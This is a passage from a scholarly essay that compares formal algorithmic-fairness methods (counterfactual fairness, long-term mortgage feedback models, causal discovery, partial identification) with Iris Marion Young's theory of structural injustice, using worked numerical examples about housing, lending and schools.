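Impact remediation avoids counterfactuals about race but loses this information. It can rank schools without an account of how the disparity arose, provided that there are good estimates of what a calculus teacher would achieve in each. The origin of the disparity matters more at an earlier stage, when someone lists the possible interventions. Bynum and colleagues recognise this and want experts to study the mechanisms behind a disparity first. They expect an intervention to work better the more it disrupts those mechanisms. But the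 optimisation would not reveal that the list was too short. For example, if students skip the exam mainly because their families cannot afford college, the method will still only find the best schools in which to place 100 calculus teachers. *Causal Humility* (2026) makes the general point that leaving a mechanism out of a causal model is no evidence that it doesn't exist in society.

### When decisions feed back into inequality

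Both New York studies consider one round of spending. Structural injustice usually lasts because the results of one round become the starting point for the next, as when Lisa's decision to leave work helps keep women's wages low. Research on long-term fairness examines decisions that change the population they apply to. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), one common approach, performative prediction, assumes that each predictive model produces its own population, which the institution can observe only after it starts using the model.

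Zhang and Hosoi (2024) build a model of this kind for mortgages in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* and connect it explicitly to Young. Each applicant has a probability π of making payments on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is at least β, without considering race. In each round, π rises by k for approved borrowers who pay on time, because they build up credit and wealth. It falls by c × k for those who pay late, where c measures how severe the consequences of a late payment are. It doesn't change for applicants the lender rejects.

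An approved borrower's expected change is k × [π − c(1 − π)], which is positive only if π is greater than c / (1 + c). If k is 8 percentage points and c is 3, the break-even point is 75 per cent. A borrower with a 90 per cent chance of paying on time can then expect to gain 4.8 points, while one with a 60 per cent chance can expect to lose 4.8. If c were 1, the break-even point would be 50 per cent and both borrowers could expect to gain.

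In an invented example, half of an advantaged group and a quarter of a disadvantaged group have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and everyone else has a 60 per cent chance. The table shows each group's expected average after one round if the lender lends only to people above the break-even point.

| Policy | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 75.0% | 67.5% | 7.5 |
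| Penalty c = 3 for everyone | 77.4% | 68.7% | 8.7 |
| Penalty c = 2 for everyone | 77.8% | 68.9% | 8.9 |
| Penalty c = 1 for the disadvantaged group, 3 for the other | 77.4% | 70.3% | 7.1 |

The lender in the second row treats equally reliable applicants alike, and the gap still widens, because more of the advantaged group can benefit from a loan. Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version of this for cases where the advantaged group has more people above every level of π. Changing the threshold then either perpetuates the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. Elsewhere in the paper they conclude that no common threshold will narrow the gap, which is slightly too strong. If c is 3, and π is 60 per cent for all advantaged applicants and 40 per cent for all disadvantaged applicants, a threshold of 50 per cent does narrow the gap, but only by giving the advantaged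 group loans that can be expected to hurt them.

They then compare changing the threshold with two structural interventions, which reduce c either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. They assume that the same resources have twice the effect when the policymaker concentrates them on one group, as in the last two rows of the table. The last row also requires a separate threshold for each group. Zhang and Hosoi cite American discrimination law as the reason for a common threshold, and a late-payment penalty that depended on race would presumably face the same legal problem.

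In simulations of 20 rounds, the best policy depended on the policymaker's priorities. Changing the threshold tended to work best for a policymaker who cared mostly about equal outcomes, because making the advantaged group worse off counts as progress towards equality. Reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group was more often best for one who cared mostly about overall gains. The published scoring formula casts some doubt on these results because it takes the absolute value of each group's change, so a loss would raise the score as much as an equal gain. If the simulations used the formula as printed, they would overstate the case for changing the threshold.

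Zhang and Hosoi also estimated the risk of late payment for people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants had the more favourable distribution at every level, so the theorem's conditions held. When c was below 1, both Black and white applicants approached certain repayment under every policy. When c was higher and the policymaker could reduce it greatly, reducing it for everyone was the best policy. The risk estimates use only four facts about each loan and count a single late payment as a failure, so they are more useful for illustrating the model than for describing Massachusetts. The data also leave out people who never applied because they could not afford a home, which probably makes the racial gap look too small.

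*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a model with limited places and feedback between generations, in which chance alone can open a gap between two groups that start out equal, even though selection is fair and based on merit. Equality may not last, so a single successful intervention would not be enough. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) cites earlier research in which forbidding any direct effect of a protected attribute on decisions hindered long-term fairness, although its own analysis suggests that short-term and long-term fairness need not always conflict. The mortgage example has this conflict, because the only policy in the table that narrows the gap treats the groups differently.

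### Changing a structure or redistributing within it

Users of the New York methods choose how to redistribute a fixed number of teachers among schools, while school funding, housing and the importance of entrance exams stay the same. Bynum and colleagues also mention a more ambitious use of their method, which is to choose a minimum outcome for every group and calculate the smallest budget that would achieve it. A city could then learn how much it should spend, as well as where to spend it.

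The penalty c in the mortgage model is closer to social structure because it is a rule that every borrower faces, like the number of months' rent in Sandy's deposit. Zhang and Hosoi suggest real-world ways to lower it, such as softening the effect of one late payment on a credit score or letting borrowers postpone payments during a crisis. For tenants, the equivalent would be to make one missed payment less likely to lead to eviction. Zhang and Hosoi also admit that a more radical change, such as restructuring debt markets altogether, is difficult to model or evaluate.

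*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a large review of automated decision systems, raises doubts about how much improving allocation can achieve. It distinguishes the people at greatest risk from those who would gain most from help, who may be different people. For example, an American programme required unemployed workers to use employment services if it predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time, but the services helped those at moderate risk most. Choosing between the two groups requires deciding whether need or the expected gain from help matters more. The review also cites theoretical work showing that, when resources are very scarce, adding more usually achieves more than targeting them better. In Wisconsin, facts about schools and districts were as useful as individual risk scores for directing help to pupils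 likely to drop out, which suggests that much of the predictable risk lay in the schools' circumstances.

Liu and colleagues report a deeper objection from the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who argues that causal studies' need for well-defined interventions favours small changes to the status quo. Researchers try to isolate the effect of one change by holding everything else fixed, but a structural change alters many things at once.

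The model of Sandy's city can illustrate the objection once it includes a shortage of flats. Of its 210 renters, only the hundred who start with 10,000 dollars can pay the deposit after buying a car. Suppose that there are only a hundred flats, and that rents do not change. If the city abolishes deposits, all 210 renters can compete for the flats, and Sandy's chances improve from zero to nearly one in two, but only a hundred renters get a flat, as before. If the city keeps the deposit and builds 110 more flats, the new flats stand empty, because nobody else can pay three months' rent in advance. A researcher who tested either policy alone would find that it housed no additional people, even though the two policies together would house everyone.

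A causal model can represent this version of Young's birdcage. It has to allow for interference, because a flat rented by one person is no longer available to another, and it needs variables for both the deposit and the number of flats. The analyst also has to think of changing the two together. Twenty possible reforms can be combined in more than a million ways, and the present city offers little evidence about most of these combinations, because deposits there have always been three months' rent and flats have always been scarce.

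## Power, responsibility and group difference

An analyst with a perfect model of Sandy's city, including the right equations for savings, deposits, rents and the supply of flats, could work out which combination of reforms would house everyone. Young would still ask who has the authority to make those reforms, who has a duty to press for them, and which group differences a just city should keep. Modellers often omit these matters only because their task does not require them, but some would be missing from any model because they are judgements about what people owe one another.

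### Justice beyond distribution

Young (2014) argues in *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter reprinted from a 1990 book, that justice covers decision-making, the division of labour and culture as well as who gets what. Young holds that institutions should allow people to develop their capacities and to cooperate, and uses the terms "oppression" and "domination" for the two ways of preventing this.

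Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, uses this to criticise fairness measures. Most of them are rules of local distribution, which constrain how one algorithm shares out loans, risk scores or errors. Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology giant has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. The company also supplies the local bank's loan software and ensures that it satisfies equality of opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan on offer, and the company boasts of having put social justice into practice. But she will probably sink into debt, because rents are still high.

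The case shows convincingly that a fair loan decision can leave an injustice in place, but not that a formal model must ignore the injustice. A modeller could include rents and the company's expansion, which the bank's software omits because the bank asked only about loans.

Power is harder to spot in a model, but a model can represent it. Imagine two cities where the deposit is one month's rent. In one, a board elected by tenants and landlords sets the figure, and in the other, landlords alone set it. If renters fare equally well in both cities this year, every measure of distribution gives the two the same score. Yet the equations for the deposit differ, because tenants' wishes affect it only in the city with the board. An analyst can show this difference by asking what would happen to the deposit in each city if landlords wanted three months' rent. But someone building a model to predict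 who gets a flat would have little reason to include anybody's wishes, since the deposit never varies in the data.

### Which ideal of equality?

Even as a rule of distribution, counterfactual fairness does not match any one familiar ideal of equality. Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may apply for a position and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. A university that ranks applicants by raw test scores can satisfy this requirement. Counterfactual fairness is more demanding because it takes into account how people came by their scores.

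That brings it closer to substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires everyone to have had a sufficient chance to become qualified. But a decision can still meet one standard and fail the other. When school funding was independent of group, a ranking that favoured applicants from well-funded schools was counterfactually fair, although applicants from other schools never had the same chance to learn. Now suppose that men and women have equal opportunities to train for a building firm's strength test, and more men pass. This result can satisfy substantive equality of opportunity, which takes natural abilities as given, but it violates counterfactual fairness because some of the women would have passed if they had been men.

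Luck egalitarians go further and object whenever some people are worse off than others through no choice of their own. An analyst could move towards this ideal by protecting every unchosen trait, including natural ability and parents' wealth. A university would then have very little left in U to rank people by. The criterion therefore expresses a different ideal depending on what the analyst puts into A, and that choice needs a moral defence.

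Young's objection would hold whichever of these choices was made. The essay *Equality*, which builds on Young's work, distinguishes a concern with gaps between people from a concern with the social relations that produce the gaps. Suppose a company has 100 employees, half from each of two groups, and ten of them manage the other ninety. If promotion is fair, each group may end up with five managers. Ninety people still take orders, and a rule about who gets promoted cannot settle whether they should have more control over their work.

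### Five forms of oppression

Young uses five categories to describe oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. She does not think a single criterion could describe the oppression of women, Black Americans, old people and disabled people alike. *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2023) points out that a group may face several of these forms of oppression at once. Measuring oppression with a single number would require a way to weigh, say, fear of attack against lack of authority at work, and Young offers none.

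The table shows how a formal model might represent each form. A constraint here is a condition that a policy must meet, such as the limit on counterfactual privilege in the New York study.

| Form | Possible variable | Possible constraint | What stays outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: one group's work steadily benefits another | How much labour or income passes between groups each year | Workers keep at least a set share | Which terms of work are unjust |
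| Marginalisation: the labour system cannot or will not use some people | Who takes part in work and public life | Nobody loses basic rights by depending on welfare | Why taking part matters to people who already have food and shelter |
| Powerlessness: some people take orders and rarely give them | Who directs whom | Everyone affected by a decision has a vote | How much authority is legitimate |
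| Cultural imperialism: a dominant group's experience becomes the norm | How stereotypes affect people's treatment | Tests must work equally well for each group | Whether the model's own categories repeat the norm |
| Violence: people face attack because of their group | The risk of attack and how people change their lives to avoid it | A ceiling on that risk | What everyone else owes the people at risk |

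Young objects that John Roemer's formal definition of exploitation directs attention to outcomes and away from institutions. Under this definition, which Young quotes, someone is exploited if every bundle of goods they could receive embodies less labour than they put in. Suppose a worker puts in 40 hours a week and can receive only goods that took 30 hours or less to make. The worker is exploited, because the gap is at least ten hours. If the government gave the worker goods that took another ten hours to make, the gap could close for a week, but it would reopen as soon as the transfers stopped.

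This is a good objection to the definition but a weaker one to formal modelling. A model with dated variables could include the rules about pay and show the ten hours going to the employer every week. It could also include what the worker would live on after refusing the job. That would address a point Young takes from the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, that the exchange happens within structures that give workers few options. Two people could still agree on every equation and disagree about whether the lack of options makes the job coercive.

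A variable for income cannot fully represent marginalisation. Young argues that many old people have the means to live comfortably and still suffer from uselessness, boredom and a lack of self-respect. Welfare can also create a new injustice when it gives officials the power to intrude on claimants' privacy and decide what they need. A city that raised benefits while tightening inspections might therefore reduce poverty but increase domination. A model could include both effects, but few datasets about benefits record how officials treat people.

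### One group's life as the standard

Cultural imperialism causes the most trouble for a modeller because it can affect the choice of variables. The Center for Stateless Society's *Five Faces of State Oppression* quotes Young's definition, in which a dominant group's experience and culture become universal and count as the norm. An employer might rank applicants by years of unbroken employment. To be counterfactually fair, it could credit a mother with the years she would have worked if she had been a man. She would move up the ranking, but the employer would still measure her against a career without children, and the job might still require hours that no parent of small children can manage.

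Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, discusses a similar worry about the American constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that a principle of non-discrimination is inadequate, because treating people equally when their social advantages are very unequal fails to remedy important inequalities and sometimes reinforces them. Young broadly agrees, but thinks that Fiss makes social groups sound too much like natural objects.

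Counterfactual fairness can also erase a difference that justice requires an institution to notice. Suppose a university predicts how many hours of sign-language interpreting each student will need. A deaf student needs ten hours a week and would need none if hearing. If deafness is a protected attribute, counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both cases. A university that predicted zero for everybody would meet this requirement and leave the deaf student unable to follow lectures.

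Defenders can fairly reply that nobody should use the criterion for this purpose, or that a one-sided limit like the one on counterfactual privilege would allow extra help. A better reply is that the formula requires equal treatment, but that treatment can be designed around any group's needs. Captioning every lecture would also satisfy the formula, and would take the deaf student's situation as the standard. The university will consider captions only if somebody has listed them as an option. In this example, then, the advantaged group becomes the norm because of how people use the formula, and better consultation could correct that.

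Young and the formal methods differ more deeply over what a group is. Young contrasts social groups with aggregates, which classify people by any attribute, such as eye colour or make of car. In a formula, the variable A treats a group as an aggregate. In the 1990 text, Young held that a shared sense of identity makes a group, and that outsiders can create one by force. In wartime France, for example, the Vichy authorities marked out Jews who had assimilated so fully that they had no specifically Jewish identity, and these people then came to see themselves as a group. Young's later work relies more on social position. Thinking in terms of positions implies that including people from marginalised groups is not enough if the positions themselves still carry disadvantage (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

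Young does not want group differences to disappear. She considers Roman Catholics in the United States a distinct group with their own practices, but no longer an oppressed one. Her ideal is therefore not a world in which A affects nothing. An analyst could use path-specific methods to keep the effects that express a way of life and remove those that limit people's opportunities, but many effects do both. For example, a neighbourhood may keep a language alive and also have bad schools.

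### Deciding which cases are alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that algorithms can fail even at treating like cases alike, which many people would consider their strong point. Their example is a mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts who will repay. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another is a couple who live beside a polluting highway in a district that lenders once redlined. The software treats these applicants the same as one who is just as likely to default but has suffered no such disadvantage.

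In their causal diagram, structural injustice is a confounder, a common cause of the facts on the application and the risk of default. Deleting race from the data doesn't help, because the injustice has effects in unexpected places. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods, for instance, are hotter because they have more paving and fewer trees. Deleting race also makes it harder for the lender to find out how far injustice has shaped the predictions.

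Computer scientists have a formula for treating like cases alike. For a decision between yes and no, it is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p is an applicant's chance of approval and d is the distance between two applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lender considers only the risk of default, the distance between the single mother and the more fortunate applicant is 0, so they must have the same chance. If the lender decides that the lack of childcare makes her case different and sets the distance at 0.3, her chance may be up to 30 percentage points higher. It may also be 30 points lower, or the same. The formula only limits how much the treatment of two people may differ, and somebody has to supply both the distance and the reason for favouring her.

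Equal decisions can also have unequal consequences. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a lender who rejects two similarly placed applicants, a Black woman and a white woman. The refusal may harm the Black woman more, because it combines with other decisions against her in other parts of her life. They want lenders to consider such effects and to ask whether their own judgment is biased. They also want lenders to look for alternatives to a plain refusal, such as a lower rate or help from social services. If a lender cannot tell how much injustice has disadvantaged an applicant, they think the lender should give that person the benefit of the doubt while gathering more information.

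Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that procedural justice needs deliberation that only humans can do. Their argument partly supports this, since no calculation can settle what makes two cases morally alike without a moral premise, and the people a decision affects have a claim to hear and dispute that premise. It is less clear that a human must deliberate afresh about each applicant. Once people have agreed that lack of childcare should count in an applicant's favour, software can apply the rule, perhaps more consistently than loan officers would. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also expect decision-makers' biases to match existing injustice more often than they oppose it, which is a reason to be careful about leaving too much to their discretion.

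They also say that predictive systems cannot find better options, because those options involve counterfactual situations missing from the data. That is a fair criticism of software that only predicts defaults, but causal models are designed to answer counterfactual questions, and current language models can readily suggest a lower rate or a childcare grant. The better reason to keep people in charge is that somebody has to be accountable for the decision. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach grant that many formal strategies could be amended to represent injustice less superficially.

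### Responsibility without blame

In Young's theory, people can have a duty to change an unjust structure without being to blame for it. Young distinguishes her "social connection model" from ordinary legal liability in five ways. She does not single out perpetrators, she judges the background conditions that people usually take for granted, and she focuses more on the future than the past. In her model, people share the responsibility and can meet it only through collective action.

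Himmelreich and Lim use an accident to explain how duty is separate from blame. Someone who spills water on your laptop through no fault of their own does not deserve blame but may still have to pay for the repair. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the spill has one identifiable cause, whereas Sandy's homelessness has thousands.

In Sandy's city, ending deposits and building flats reduce homelessness only in combination. A landlord who drops the deposit cannot reduce homelessness alone, and neither can a developer who builds a flat but asks for a deposit. Neither would therefore count as responsible under a test of individual contribution. A causal model can represent the fact that the two measures work only together, which makes joint action necessary, but it cannot establish that the landlord and the developer ought to act.

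Four considerations affect how much a person or organisation should do, and Kasirzadeh applies them to the makers of algorithms:

- **Power:** how much influence they have over the process. In a model, this could be the set of variables they are able to change.
- **Privilege:** how much they benefit from the present arrangement, which a model could include as a variable.
- **Interest:** what they stand to gain or lose from reform, which an analyst could estimate by simulating the reform.
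- **Collective ability:** whether they belong to a body that can already coordinate people, such as a union, a religious organisation or a group of shareholders.

A planner could also add a constraint that places the burdens of reform mainly on the powerful, but it would be based on a view about responsibility that the planner already held. By these standards, the technology company in Mandy's city has a much greater duty than her neighbours. Kasirzadeh adds that computer scientists are also citizens, so their responsibility doesn't end with a fair algorithm.

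In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) extend shared responsibility to everyone who takes part in the social structure behind biased AI. They define AI bias as a form of structural injustice, in which AI systems and other social factors together worsen existing inequalities. In medicine, the bias can start before developers write any code. Cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people in the United States, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is similarly severe. Developers also need digital health records, which are scarcer in poor countries.

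A diagnostic tool for cystic fibrosis could therefore be counterfactually fair to each patient even if nobody builds one for sickle cell anaemia. Auditors who examine only the finished tool would miss this. They could detect it with a larger model that included research budgets and the choice of diseases, so the omission again comes from habit rather than a limit of the mathematics. A drawback of the wide definition is that a developer who was careless with data could point to the funding system and say that everyone is responsible. Himmelreich and Lim guard against this by allowing that some people may still deserve blame for their part in an injustice.

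### What comparing groups can reveal

Group statistics are still useful, and Young herself defends comparing groups in *Equality of Whom?* (2002). *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) quotes that article's definition of structural inequality. Under this definition, some people face constraints on their freedom and material well-being relative to others whose social positions give them more options or easier access to benefits. These constraints are the cumulative effect of the possibilities that people's social positions give them. Because the definition is comparative, looking at individuals one at a time would not be enough to apply it.

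Suppose two towns each have 100 people, half of whom die at 60 and half at 80. A measure of inequality between individuals gives the same result for both towns. But suppose each town also has two groups of fifty. In the first town, the early deaths are split evenly between the groups, so the average age at death is 70 in both. In the second, forty of the early deaths occur in one group and ten in the other, so the averages are 64 and 76. This twelve-year gap gives investigators a reason to examine whether the groups' social positions contributed to it, though it does not prove injustice or identify a cause.

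In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend formal methods in a similar spirit, treating definitions of fairness primarily as diagnostic tools. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial facial analysis worked significantly worse for women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and later research and campaigning led some governments to restrict facial recognition. The original study did not need to offer a solution to have these effects.

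Formal definitions can also make their own omissions visible. Courts in the United States use software to estimate the "risk" of releasing a defendant before trial. At a bail hearing, the relevant risk is that the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Some tools instead predict any missed court appearance, and many people miss court because they have no transport or are confused about the date. A judge might make the same mistake when judging risk privately, but nobody could inspect the judge's reasoning. Once the definition is written down, a defendant's lawyer can object to it, and a city might find that it needs to provide transport to court more than it needs jail space.

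Abebe and colleagues warn that a diagnostic measure can become a target. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of another group's rate, American regulators treat this as strong evidence of discrimination. They meant the ratio as a guideline, but some practitioners now enforce it strictly and overlook other kinds of bias. A college could similarly equalise its admission offers and feel less pressure to help improve schools in poor neighbourhoods. Diagnosing a problem also may not lead to its treatment. Abebe and colleagues give the example of homelessness, which persists for lack of will or agreement even though its extent is well known.

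## What data can establish about a causal model of society

Death records can show that one group dies twelve years earlier than another on average, but not why. Explaining the gap requires a causal model, and several models usually fit the same records. Better data can rule out some of them, but some disagreements about which model is right would remain even if researchers had perfect records and could run any experiment.

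### Two cities with the same statistics

In each of two imaginary cities, half of the people who apply for a flat get one. A is the applicant's group, coded 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the applicant gets a flat. U is a background variable that is 0 or 1 equally often in both groups.

- In the lottery city, **Y = U**. Landlords draw lots and ignore groups.
- In the divided city, **Y = 1 if U differs from A**, and otherwise 0. Half of the landlords rent only to group 0, the other half rent only to group 1, and chance decides which kind an applicant meets.

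| | Lottery city, as group 0 | Lottery city, as group 1 | Divided city, as group 0 | Divided city, as group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with U = 0 | No flat | No flat | No flat | Flat |
| Applicant with U = 1 | Flat | Flat | Flat | No flat |

In both cities, half of each group gets a flat. An experiment would not distinguish the cities either, because if researchers sent out applications and chose each applicant's group at random, half of each group's applications would succeed in both cities. But suppose a landlord has turned away someone from group 0. Had this person belonged to group 1, the landlord would still have turned them away in the lottery city but would have accepted them in the divided city.

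Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" even when researchers have experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Equal group averages hide opposite effects on individuals in the divided city, as they do in the earlier example of a population with two backgrounds.

Kusner and colleagues' definition does not always detect this, because it compares probabilities given what the institution has recorded. If nobody records which landlord an applicant met, everyone in the divided city has an even chance of a flat as a member of either group, so the city passes. A stricter version in the paper's supplement requires each person's result to stay the same whichever group they belong to, and only the lottery city passes it. Kusner and colleagues prefer the version with probabilities, partly because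 they find it more elegant.

Researchers could tell the cities apart by sending every landlord several pairs of applications, which would reveal that those in the divided city each always chose one group. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating causal models in general as conjectures and revising them when someone measures a previously hidden variable. But this only works if the missing measurement can be made, and nobody can rerun an applicant's childhood with the applicant in the other group.

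This matters more for counterfactual fairness than for Young's theory. Her claims are about the causes of a group's disadvantage, not one tenant's, and an experiment can in principle test such claims. A city that abolished deposits in randomly chosen districts would learn something about the effects of deposits without knowing which tenants got their flats because of the change. But governments rarely run such experiments, so researchers mostly rely on records of society as it is. These leave four things uncertain: whether the records omit a common cause, which way the model's arrows point, what form its equations take, and whether the recorded categories and outcomes measure what they should.

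### Hidden common causes

In the segregated version of the test-score example, the groups' average scores were 14 points apart, and 4 of those points came from school funding. An analyst without funding records would attribute all 14 points to group membership. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change a conclusion. A factor that is 50 percentage points more common in the advantaged group, as good funding was, would have to raise scores by 28 points to account for the whole gap. Good funding raised them by only 8. If the analyst can't think of a factor with more than three times the effect of school funding, the conclusion that group membership matters is fairly safe.

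The calculation does not show whether funding is a rival explanation or one of the ways group membership harms people. That depends on the history of how members of the disadvantaged group came to live in badly funded districts.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) applies this kind of analysis to counterfactual fairness. It gives a fast way to find the worst violation that a hidden common cause of two variables could produce, given an assumed strength. Predictors trained to be counterfactually fair became less fair as the assumed strength increased, but even at high strengths their fairness deteriorated less than that of predictors trained on all the data or on everything except the protected attributes. This is a good practical argument for using an imperfect causal model rather than none.

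For path-specific fairness, *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on three quantities: the direct effect of the protected attribute, its indirect effect, and the "spurious" effect, which is the association produced by other factors that influence both the attribute and the outcome. The analyst chooses a number, Γ, for the strength of unmeasured confounding. A value of 1 means there is none, and the bounds widen as Γ rises. Schröder and colleagues then train a predictor to keep these effects close to zero even in the worst case the bounds allow.

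In a test of the method on simulated data with a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome, the direct effect lay between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary predictor. Training for fairness without allowing for hidden causes left it at 0.05 to 0.06, and training with the bounds reduced it to between 0.00 and 0.01. The ordinary fairness method had already removed most of the indirect effect, so it failed mainly on the direct effect, which the hidden cause confounded.

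They also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American inmates. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so this result shows that the method works as intended but not that they chose Γ well. The bounds are certain to contain the truth only if Γ is large enough, and the data do not determine how large that is, so analysts have to rely on their knowledge of the subject or on rules of thumb.

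### Bounds in place of answers

Another approach is to report every answer that the data allow. Suppose that landlords in an experiment accept 70 per cent of applications from group 1 and 40 per cent from group 0. Changing group would then change the result for between 30 and 90 per cent of applicants. The figure is 30 if everyone who would succeed as a member of group 0 would also succeed in group 1, and 90 if as few applicants as possible would succeed whichever group they belonged to. The experiment therefore shows that discrimination is common, but leaves its extent very uncertain.

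*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this for observational data. Its algorithm draws thousands of combinations of hidden variables and equations that fit the records, without assuming that the equations are linear, and calculates the fairness measure for each. If every recorded variable has a finite number of possible values, the hidden variables can also be limited to a finite number of values without loss of generality. For four yes-or-no variables, a hidden variable with 17 possible values is enough.

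Rho and colleagues applied the algorithm to COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Nabi and colleagues also studied, and counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The spurious effect of race was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, with Black defendants more likely to get a high score. The direct and indirect effects were both zero, so they concluded that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

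Both results follow largely from the graph. An automatic procedure and some background knowledge had produced a graph with no chain of arrows from race to the score, only hidden factors that influence race and the other variables. Changing a defendant's race in such a model cannot change the score, so the spurious effect equals the observed gap between the groups, 25.4 points. The narrow interval is less informative than it looks, because its centre can be found by subtraction. The data were less conclusive for sex, where the graph ruled out less. The interval for the indirect effect included zero, so even the effect's direction was uncertain.

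Rho and colleagues do not treat the zero as proof that COMPAS is fair. They suggest that a defendant's ZIP code might be one of the hidden factors, and they argue that a gap arising in this way is still unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score. That seems right. But if another analyst drew an arrow from race to ZIP code, on the grounds that race affects where people live because landlords and lenders treat applicants differently by race, COMPAS would violate counterfactual fairness on the same data.

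### Which way the arrows point

Causal discovery procedures are designed to infer a causal graph from data alone. The pattern of correlations sometimes indicates the direction of an arrow. Suppose that test scores and family connections are unrelated among a college's applicants, and that the college admits anyone who is strong in either. Among the students it admits, those with low scores must have good connections, so the two are related. This pattern is evidence that scores and connections both cause admission.

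Often there is no such clue. If districts with well-funded schools also have expensive houses, the reason may be that good schools attract rich buyers, or that expensive houses bring in more property tax for schools. The causal graphs for these two explanations imply the same correlation. Both explanations are probably true, as in Young's account of suburbs, and an analyst would need records from several years to represent the feedback loop between them.

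In *Causal Humility*, Khadija Zanna and three colleagues ran three well-known procedures on the census income data that several fairness studies have used. The outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The PC procedure checks which variables stay related when others are held fixed, and assumes that the data omit no common causes. GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score. FCI works much like PC but allows for hidden common causes, and leaves an arrow's direction open when the data do not determine it.

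- **PC** found a direct arrow from sex to income. It also found several indirect routes, through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours.
- **GES** found a much sparser graph. It kept the direct arrow from sex to income but had no route from race to income.
- **FCI** left most of the relevant relationships unresolved. Among race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a fully directed route to income.

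No route from any of these attributes to income appeared in all three graphs. An auditor who used only GES might report that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues point out that the result shows only that one procedure found no route from race to income among these variables.

They do not claim that the three graphs are equally believable, and background knowledge could settle some of the disagreement. For example, nobody's salary determines their age. A more serious problem for the study of structural injustice is that the data used by all three procedures contain nothing on inherited wealth, discrimination by employers or unequal access to schools. Even if the procedures had agreed perfectly, their shared graph would have covered only how facts on a census form relate to one another. An analyst who wants the graph to include institutions has to add them, whether the idea comes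 from historians, residents or a language model.

### Being fair in several possible worlds

People who agree on the arrows in a causal model may still disagree about its equations. In the law school study, one model treated the unexplained part of each grade as a separate error, while in another, students' results depended partly on a single hidden variable called knowledge. To avoid choosing between rival models, the same four researchers proposed later in 2017 to train one predictor to be approximately fair under several of them (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, *When Worlds Collide*).

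Analysts who disagree about the causal model have to settle for approximate fairness. Suppose one believes group membership lowers applicants' test scores by 10 points, and another believes it lowers them by 6 and attributes the rest of the gap to something else. A university gives each applicant the rating w × X − c × A, where X is the score and A is 0 for members of the group and 1 for everyone else. The rating is exactly fair under the first analyst's model only if c is 10w, and under the second's only if c is 6w. Both conditions hold only if w and c are zero, which means giving every applicant the same rating. Russell and colleagues make the general point that, as the number of rival models grows, the only predictors that are exactly fair in all of them are constant.

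The university can do better by accepting a small error. If w is 1 and c is 8, changing an applicant's group moves the rating by 2 points according to either analyst. Russell and colleagues call the permitted change ε. For models in which the counterfactual is uncertain, they require the change to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum over all models of the average amount by which the change exceeds ε)

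where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. They choose the smallest λ that achieves the required fairness.

The researchers tested this on the law school data, using the two models just described, and on data about Florida defendants, using models that disagreed about whether a person's criminal record directly influences the COMPAS score. In both experiments, the condition had to hold for 95 per cent of people in both models. Predictions became less accurate as the researchers reduced ε, but with the Florida data they were still clearly better than a constant predictor even when δ was small. The loosest setting, δ = 0.5, is a weak guarantee for any individual because the change could exceed ε with probability one half.

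One could instead estimate how likely each model is to be true and average the predictions. Russell and colleagues object that an average may be badly unfair to somebody in every model, and that a regulator may want to know the worst case. Their method suits a dispute between two experts who have each written down a model. It is less useful when nobody has a good model, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, because it still needs a finite list of candidates. The models on the list may also all omit the same thing. For example, no model in the two experiments has a variable for a school's budget or a police department's patrols.

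Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, try to do without equations by training a neural network to summarise each person's record. One predictor predicts the outcome from the summary alone, and another uses both the summary and the person's group. The network learns to produce summaries that make the first predictor accurate and the second no more accurate. The summary is then meant to capture a hidden cause of the outcome that is unrelated to group.

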